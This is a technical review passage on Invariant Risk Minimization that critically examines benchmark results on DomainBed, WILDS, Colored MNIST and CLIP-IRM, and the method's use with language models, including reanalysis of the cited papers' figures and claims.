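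### Newer solvers and the limits of an exact inner solution

Recent solvers for two-level problems can avoid the Hessian. *Solving bilevel optimization via sequential minimax optimization* (2025) describes how penalties can turn such a problem into a minimax problem that can be solved using only first derivatives. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses a first-order method of this type with a linear classifier at the lower level, although its goal is robustness across groups in the data rather than IRM.

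Applied to IRM, the idea would be to penalise the amount by which a better head could lower the risk:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\; \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \rho\left(R^e(w \circ \Phi) - \min_v R^e(v \circ \Phi)\right)$$

The term in brackets is zero exactly when the shared head is optimal, so it directly measures violations of the original constraint, but it can still be a poor guide for training. In the three-variable regression with features $(X_1, cX_2)$ and $\sigma^2 = 10$, replacing the head $(1, 0)$ with the best linear head lowers the risk from 10 to 0.909 whenever $c$ is non-zero. The penalty is therefore 9.09 for every non-zero $c$, however small, and zero at $c = 0$, so it has no gradient to move $c$ towards zero.

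Stopping the inner optimisation early restores the slope. One gradient step of size 0.001 from the same head lowers the risk by 0.39 at $c = 1$ and by only 0.004 at $c = 0.1$, so a penalty on this reduction does favour a smaller $c$. For a small step $\alpha$, the reduction is approximately

$$R^e(w) - R^e\left(w - \alpha\,\nabla_w R^e\right) \approx \alpha\left\|\nabla_w R^e\right\|^2,$$

which is the IRMv0 penalty multiplied by the step size.

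## Results on realistic datasets and pretrained models

Training a network with an IRM penalty requires choosing a penalty weight, a learning rate and a stopping point. On Colored MNIST, validation on the training environments favours a network that relies on colour, because colour predicts the label better there than the digit does. Choosing by test accuracy, as Arjovsky and colleagues partly did, avoids this problem, but it uses labels from an environment that the method is supposed to handle without having seen it.

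### Model selection and DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much the choice of validation data matters. They built DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets that each contain several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Each environment takes a turn as the test environment while the network trains on the others. Every method gets the same number of randomly drawn settings, and the suite compares three ways of choosing among them:

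- accuracy on held-out data from the training environments
- accuracy on a training environment left out of training
- accuracy on held-out data from the test environment, without early stopping

Leaving out a training environment works badly when there are only two, because the IRM constraint then has nothing to compare. The other two rules gave these accuracies (in per cent):

| Data used to choose the model | Colored MNIST: ERM, IRM | Mean of seven datasets: ERM, IRM |
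|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 51.5, 52.0 | 66.6, 65.4 |
| Test environment | 57.8, 67.7 | 68.7, 66.9 |

The Colored MNIST figures are averages over three environments, with colour noise of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, each used once for testing. IRM's ten-point advantage on this dataset almost disappears when model selection uses only the training environments.

ERM has the higher mean under both model-selection rules, but with selection on the training environments most of its lead comes from DomainNet, the largest dataset, where ERM reached 40.9% and IRM 33.9%. Without DomainNet, the means are 70.9% for ERM and 70.6% for IRM. IRM was ahead by 1.0 points on VLCS and 1.5 on Terra Incognita, and behind by about two points on both PACS and Office-Home. DomainBed therefore gives little reason to prefer IRM on photographs, but it doesn't show that the penalty always lowers accuracy.

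### Testing in nineteen environments

Even an honestly chosen model can look more invariant than it is when tested in only one environment. Zhang and colleagues tested Colored MNIST networks at 19 evenly spaced levels of colour noise from 0.05 to 0.95. At the usual level of 0.9, the ranking was IRM Games, Fishr, IRMv1, but it reversed below 0.4.

| Method, full-batch training | Mean accuracy (%) | Accuracy gap (points) |
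|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.2 | 90.7 |
| IRM Games | 65.7 | 8.8 |
| Fishr | 67.5 | 4.4 |
| IRMv1 | 67.1 | 3.4 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.4 | 0.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that IRMv1 has the best mean of the three IRM methods, based on a mean of 67.05% for Fishr. Their tables list Fishr at 67.5% or 67.9%, either of which would put it ahead of IRMv1. This discrepancy doesn't affect IRMv1's smaller gap.

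The reversal has a simple explanation. Let $A$ be a network's accuracy on images whose colour agrees with the label, and $B$ its accuracy on the rest. Changing the colour noise $\beta$ changes only the mix of the two groups, so

$$\text{accuracy}(\beta) = (1-\beta)A + \beta B.$$

This is a straight line with a mean of $(A+B)/2$ over the 19 levels and a gap of $0.9\,|A-B|$. A network that used only colour would have a mean of 50% and a gap of 90 points, which almost exactly matches ERM's results.

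IRM Games has a mean accuracy of 65.7% with a gap of 8.8 points, so its accuracy at colour noise 0.9 is either 61.8% or 69.6%. For IRMv1, it is either 65.6% or 68.7%. IRM Games can have ranked first at 0.9 only if its accuracy there was 69.6%, so its accuracy must rise as the colour becomes more misleading. It had probably learned to use colour in reverse, which raises accuracy on a single test at 0.9.

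Two well-separated test levels would give the same information as 19, apart from sampling error. We can also predict the test result from the two training environments, because the accuracy at 0.9 is the accuracy at 0.2 plus seven times the change from 0.1 to 0.2. For the colour-only network this gives $80 - 7 \times 10 = 10\%$. Someone could therefore choose a model for this benchmark without test data, but only if they knew in advance that the shift is a change in one number. Differences between hospitals or camera locations can't be reduced to one number in this way.

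Measuring accuracy in many environments can still fail to show that a model is not invariant. In the two-bit problem with little label noise, for example, the failure shows up only in the loss.

### WILDS and later benchmarks

WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) introduced in *WILDS*, replaced constructed correlations with shifts that occur in practice. Its ten datasets include tissue samples from different hospitals and photographs from different wildlife cameras. Many have separate environments for validation, which allows model selection on shifted data without touching the test environment. Three of the results were:

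| Dataset | Measure | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour tissue, new hospital (Camelyon17) | Accuracy (%) | 70.3 | 64.2 |
| Animals, new cameras (iWildCam) | Macro F1 (%) | 31.0 | 15.1 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | Accuracy in the worst group (%) | 56.0 | 66.3 |

(Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each species and then gives every species equal weight.)

The camera dataset has 243 training environments, far more than most IRM experiments, yet IRM scored half as high as ERM. Each camera supplies only about 530 photographs on average, and many species appear at few locations, so sampling noise can give even an invariant predictor a large penalty. This is one plausible reason for the poor score. IRM beat ERM only on the comments dataset, where it also had labels for the groups used to compute the test score. Giving those groups more weight in training did about as well, so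 the gain probably didn't come from the invariance penalty.

Chen and colleagues later reported better WILDS results for Pareto IRM, but broader comparisons have mostly repeated the DomainBed pattern. *A Causal Marriage between VLM and IRM from Understanding to Reasoning*, by Chen, Xiao and colleagues (a different group), gives results for ten training methods on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, DomainNet and NICO++, a newer set of photographs in varied contexts. IRM averaged 71.6% and ERM 71.8%. On DomainNet, IRM scored 47.3% and ERM 47.4%, so IRM does not always have the large deficit seen in DomainBed. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of training and has no invariance penalty, had the highest average of the ten, at 73.8%.

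### The ResNet-18 comparison

Zhang and colleagues compared constructed and natural correlations, using the same architecture and small batches for all datasets. Two of the datasets, Colored-Object and Cifar-MNIST, are built like Colored MNIST, with a background colour or a digit as the spurious feature. In CelebA, a set of face photographs, the task is to recognise a smile, and the environments differ in how strongly smiling correlates with hair colour. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the accuracy gap in percentage points in brackets.

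| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-Object | 41.1 (86.4) | 64.4 (4.2) | 66.0 (4.1) |
| Cifar-MNIST | 40.4 (85.5) | 61.5 (7.2) | 63.7 (4.9) |
| CelebA | 72.4 (10.7) | 72.5 (10.2) | 73.4 (8.8) |
| VLCS | 63.2 (12.4) | 62.7 (12.7) | 63.6 (11.6) |
| PACS | 70.0 (14.3) | 68.9 (15.0) | 70.3 (14.7) |

IRMv1 gains more than 20 points on the first two datasets and 0.1 on CelebA, but loses 0.5 and 1.0 on the last two. BLOC-IRM, which averages heads fitted to each environment, beats ERM on all five, but by no more than a point on the natural photographs. It has the smallest accuracy gap only on CelebA and VLCS among these five datasets, although Zhang and colleagues write that it does in most cases. On PACS, ERM has the smallest gap of all nine methods.

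How badly ERM itself fails explains much of the difference. In the coloured datasets, ERM follows the spurious feature because that feature predicts the label better than the object does. Suppose instead that the digit in Colored MNIST disagreed with the label 5% of the time, while the colour disagreed 15% of the time in training. The best pooled predictor would then follow the digit whenever the two conflicted, and would be right 95% of the time in every environment, which is the best a perfectly invariant predictor could do. Similarly, when Choe and colleagues removed the label noise, ERM slightly outperformed IRMv1.

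Natural photographs are closer to this second case, because people usually label them by looking at the object. The ERM gap is 10.7 points on CelebA, compared with 86.4 on Colored-Object, so ERM relies much less on the spurious feature on CelebA and there is less to correct.

PACS and VLCS also pose a different problem from Colored MNIST, where the test environment reverses a correlation whose strength already varies in training. In PACS, a network trained on photographs, cartoons and paintings but tested on sketches has to recognise shapes drawn in a new way. Sketches might be harder to classify than photographs even for a predictor that ignored style, so lower accuracy on sketches is not clear evidence of a spurious correlation. Making one head optimal for the three training styles also doesn't guarantee how the representation will behave on the fourth.

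These datasets also have few environments, and each differs from the others in many ways. The penalty can therefore remove features that would have helped at test time and keep spurious combinations of features that happen to be stable across the training environments.

### Does a larger shift explain ERM's success?

In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) offer another explanation for ERM's strong results. They argue that ERM approaches an invariant predictor when the training environments differ enough. Their classification experiment compares two versions of Colored MNIST, with training colour noise of 0.1 and 0.2 in the first and 0.1 and 0.5 in the second.

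| | Noise 0.1 and 0.2 | Noise 0.1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM accuracy at colour noise 0.9 (%) | 28.3 | 49.5 |
| IRM accuracy at colour noise 0.9 (%) | 15.2 | 57.4 |
| ERM change in accuracy after swapping colours (points) | 54.7 | 32.7 |
| IRM change in accuracy after swapping colours (points) | 67.2 | 9.9 |

For the last two rows, Zheng and Teng swapped red and green in test images with colour noise of 0.1 and measured how much accuracy changed.

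Both methods improve with the second pair of environments. ERM improves because the average reliability of colour fell from 85% to 70%, below the digit's 75%. The difference between the environments does not help ERM, because ERM pools its data. Equal amounts of data with colour noise of 0.1 and 0.5 form the same pooled distribution as a single environment with colour noise of 0.3, so ERM would learn the same predictor from either.

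Their regression experiment has the same ambiguity. It uses a version of the three-variable regression in which the noise in the effect has variance $c$ and the noise in the label has variance 1. Least squares on pooled data puts a weight of $1/(1+\bar{c})$ on the effect, where $\bar{c}$ is the average of $c$ over environments. The weight is 0.33 with three environments at $c = 1, 2, 3$ and 0.06 with thirty at $c = 1, \dots, 30$. A single environment with $c = 15.5$ would also give 0.06.

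The theorems do not rescue the argument. One of them bounds the share of $E$ environments in which an estimate is far from the true labelling function by

$$1 - \frac{\alpha + \log 2}{\log(E-1)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2E}},$$

where $\alpha$ is an upper limit on the divergence between any two environments and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. Zheng and Teng read this as showing that a larger shift lowers the error. But environments that satisfy a small limit also satisfy a larger one, so we can raise $\alpha$ and shrink the bound without changing the data. The theorem also covers any estimate, including one that is wrong in every environment, so it cannot be correct as stated. The first part resembles Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits error from below.

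The experiments support the narrower conclusion that ERM is competitive when the stable feature is the better predictor in the pooled data, and that IRM benefits when the environments differ clearly. On the swapped-colour test, the second pair of environments reduced IRM's reliance on colour much more than ERM's. The settings also matter a lot, since IRM scored 15.2% with the original noise levels, while IRMv1 reached 66.9% at those levels in the experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues.

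### Language models

*IRM – When It Works and When It Doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) was the first careful test of IRM on language. It used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models often rely on shortcuts in this task, such as treating heavy word overlap as a sign that the second sentence follows. The study began with synthetic data and a synthetic bias, then added a synthetic bias to natural data, and finally used natural data with its own bias.

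IRM's advantage over ERM was small in the naturalistic settings, where the features that should replace the bias are hard to learn. This advantage also depended on the random seed, the amount of data, and how common and how strong the bias was. As with images, reducing the use of a shortcut helps only if the model can learn something better from the same examples.

*Invariant Language Modeling* (Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues, 2022) applied IRM Games to models that predict missing words, using models of the size of DistilBERT and RoBERTa. In controlled experiments, the method reduced the effect of structured noise and of selected spurious correlations, and it improved predictions on text from new domains. It added little computation to training. Because these models predict every masked word, the experiments test whether invariance can help a general representation, not just a two-class decision.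 However, the method has the same convergence problems as IRM Games.

*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) applies a more recent method, related to IRM but not an approximation of it, to much larger language models. It trains a small model to imitate the written reasoning of a larger one. GPT-4.5 rewrites each problem in four settings that serve as environments (mathematics, medicine, law and science), while keeping the problem's logical structure.

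For each weight $d$, the method computes the average gradient $\bar{g}_d$ over the four versions and the variance $V_d$ between them, then updates the weight with

$$\bar{g}_d\, e^{-\tau V_d}.$$

Gradient alignment makes smaller changes to weights whose gradients conflict across environments. Unlike IRM, it does not require one head to be optimal in every environment, and it has no inner optimisation.

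The student model was LLaMA-2-7B, with most weights frozen and small trainable matrices, called LoRA adapters, added to its attention layers. Cheng and colleagues also trained versions with an IRM penalty on the adapters and with V-REx. The table gives mean accuracy on the shifted parts of four reasoning benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Hours per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.8 | 2.3 |
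| IRM | 66.7 | 3.8 |
| V-REx | 67.3 | 3.6 |
| Gradient alignment | 77.0 | 4.6 |

IRM's gain of about three points would be notable at this scale, but the ERM baseline is doubtful. One of the paper's ablations trains on all four settings and averages their gradients without a mask, which is nearly the same procedure as the baseline's training on the full set of rewritten problems. Yet on one benchmark the ablation scores 75.1% and ERM 65.1%, and the two differ by eight to nine points on two others. If 75.1% is the right baseline, IRM's 69.1% on that benchmark is six points worse than ordinary training.

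Unless the training code rescales the gradients first, the mask would leave almost every update unchanged. With the paper's setting of $\tau = 0.5$, it halves an update only where $V_d$ reaches about 1.4, but a gradient of total length 1, spread over the 16.8 million entries of one attention matrix, has an average squared entry of only $6 \times 10^{-8}$. The paper also reports 83 million trainable weights, although the adapter sizes it gives add up to about 17 million.

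### CLIP-IRM

CLIP is a vision model trained on pairs of images and captions. It has an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$, and training makes the vectors for matching pairs similar. For a batch of $K$ pairs, one half of the loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \frac{\exp\left(f(x_i)^\top g(t_i)/\gamma\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\left(f(x_i)^\top g(t_j)/\gamma\right)},$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $t_i$ its caption and $\gamma$ a temperature. The other half matches captions to images in the same way. To classify a new picture, the model compares it with prompts such as "a photo of a dog". In IRM's terms, the image encoder is the representation and the vectors for the class prompts form the head.

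Chen and colleagues continue the training of an existing CLIP model with environments taken from the captions:

1. A language model goes through captions from LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, and extracts the main object and one term for the background or style. These form a class vocabulary and an environment vocabulary.
2. The procedure deletes environment terms from the captions, so that a caption such as "a dog in the forest" keeps only the part about the dog.
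3. Images of the same class can exchange their cleaned captions, even if they come from different environments.
4. Training minimises the CLIP loss on the cleaned pairs plus $\lambda$ times the CLIP loss on the original pairs.

This objective has no separate risk for each environment and no gradient penalty. Chen and colleagues prove that an idealised form of it is equivalent to exact IRM, but part of the proof relies on the risk approaching zero in every environment. When the risk is zero, the IRM constraint holds whatever features the model uses, as it does for a network that has memorised its training data.

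With imperfect training, cleaning the captions also doesn't stop the image encoder from using the background. If most cows in the data stand on grass, grass in an image still helps predict the caption "cow", even after captions are exchanged between cow pictures. The procedure keeps environment words out of the class descriptions, which is a weaker aim than making the head optimal in every environment.

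The most informative results come from testing parts of the method separately. The middle column adds class names to training but does not exchange captions across environments. All figures are accuracy percentages.

| Dataset | OpenCLIP | Class names only | Full CLIP-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 98.1 | 97.8 | 98.6 |
| VLCS | 75.1 | 81.1 | 83.3 |
| Office-Home | 86.3 | 88.1 | 88.3 |
| NICO++ | 87.6 | 87.8 | 91.8 |
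| DomainNet | 75.9 | 77.4 | 78.1 |
| Mean | 84.6 | 86.4 | 88.0 |

The full method gains 3.4 points on average, and about half of that comes from class names alone. The environment part adds four points on NICO++ and no more than 2.2 elsewhere.

Model selection is a concern here too. The environment vocabulary starts from the test benchmarks' domain names, such as "sketch", "clipart" and "quickdraw", and the class vocabulary keeps terms that resemble the benchmarks' classes. The training procedure also checks out-of-distribution accuracy regularly and changes $\lambda$ if accuracy stalls. The model is not trained on labelled test images, but its designers used knowledge of the test environments that might not be available in a real deployment.

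CLIP-IRM also served as a starting point for five methods that adapt CLIP by learning prompts from a few examples. This raised average accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 points when the models were transferred from ImageNet to ten other datasets. In a separate test on classes absent from the few examples, average accuracy rose for three methods and fell for two, although the paper's text reports improvements for all five.

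A final experiment uses a version of CLIP-IRM trained on mathematical diagrams to reward a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, during reinforcement learning. The reward is higher when a passage of reasoning matches the diagram and lower when it contains terms from the environment vocabulary. Adding this reward to the ordinary ones raised accuracy on shifted problems from 57.2% to 58.8%. Without environment cleaning in the reward model, accuracy fell to 52.9%, slightly below the model's 53.3% before reinforcement learning. The invariance objective applies only to the reward model, not to Qwen2.5-VL itself.

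### Does pretraining make the penalty redundant?

In the same paper, CLIP averages 84.4% on the five image benchmarks without any training on them (the paper prints 83.4%, but the five scores give the higher figure). The smaller CLIP-IRM model, which has the same image architecture as the conventional baselines, averages 83.6%. Pretraining alone can give accuracy this high, so the model's 12-point lead over IRM's 71.6% is weak evidence for the new objective.

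CLIP's results don't establish that it has learned invariant features. Web data contain many sketches, cartoons and paintings, so its training data probably included the test styles. A model trained on such broad data may not need to generalise to a new style, but it can still rely on backgrounds or other correlations. The three-point gain from CLIP-IRM suggests that further training can help, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of environment information from that of class names chosen for the benchmarks.

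A cleaner test would fine-tune the same pretrained model with ERM and with an IRM penalty, give both the same tuning budget, and choose the settings without using data from the test environment. The pretraining data would also have to exclude the test shift. None of these studies meets all these conditions, so they don't settle whether pretraining makes invariance penalties redundant.

### The largest tests

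The table lists the largest model for each group of methods in these studies and in the earlier experiments.

| Method | Largest model | Data | Training environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM penalty on adapters, V-REx | LLaMA-2-7B, about 17 million trained weights | 124,800 generated problems | 4 |
| IRM and Fishr, image models | ViT-B/16, about 86 million weights | DomainNet, about 587,000 images | Up to 5 |
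| IRM Games, language version | RoBERTa | Text from several sources | 2 or more |
| IRMv0, BLOC-IRM, Bayesian IRM, sparse IRM | ResNet-18 | CelebA, about 200,000 images | 2 |
| Meta-IRM | One hidden layer | Colored MNIST, 50,000 images | 2 |
| ADMM | Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1,000 examples per environment | 10 |
| CLIP-IRM (no IRM penalty) | CLIP with ViT-L/14 | Captions from LAION-400M | Open list of terms |
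| Gradient alignment (no IRM penalty) | LLaMA-2-7B | 124,800 generated problems | 4 |

None of these experiments applied an IRM penalty to a frontier-scale model. The largest used a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023 and trained a number of weights equal to only about 0.25% of the model's total. The test with the most environments, 243 wildlife cameras, used a much smaller image network, and IRM did worse than ERM. No study in the table combines a large model with many well-sampled environments.
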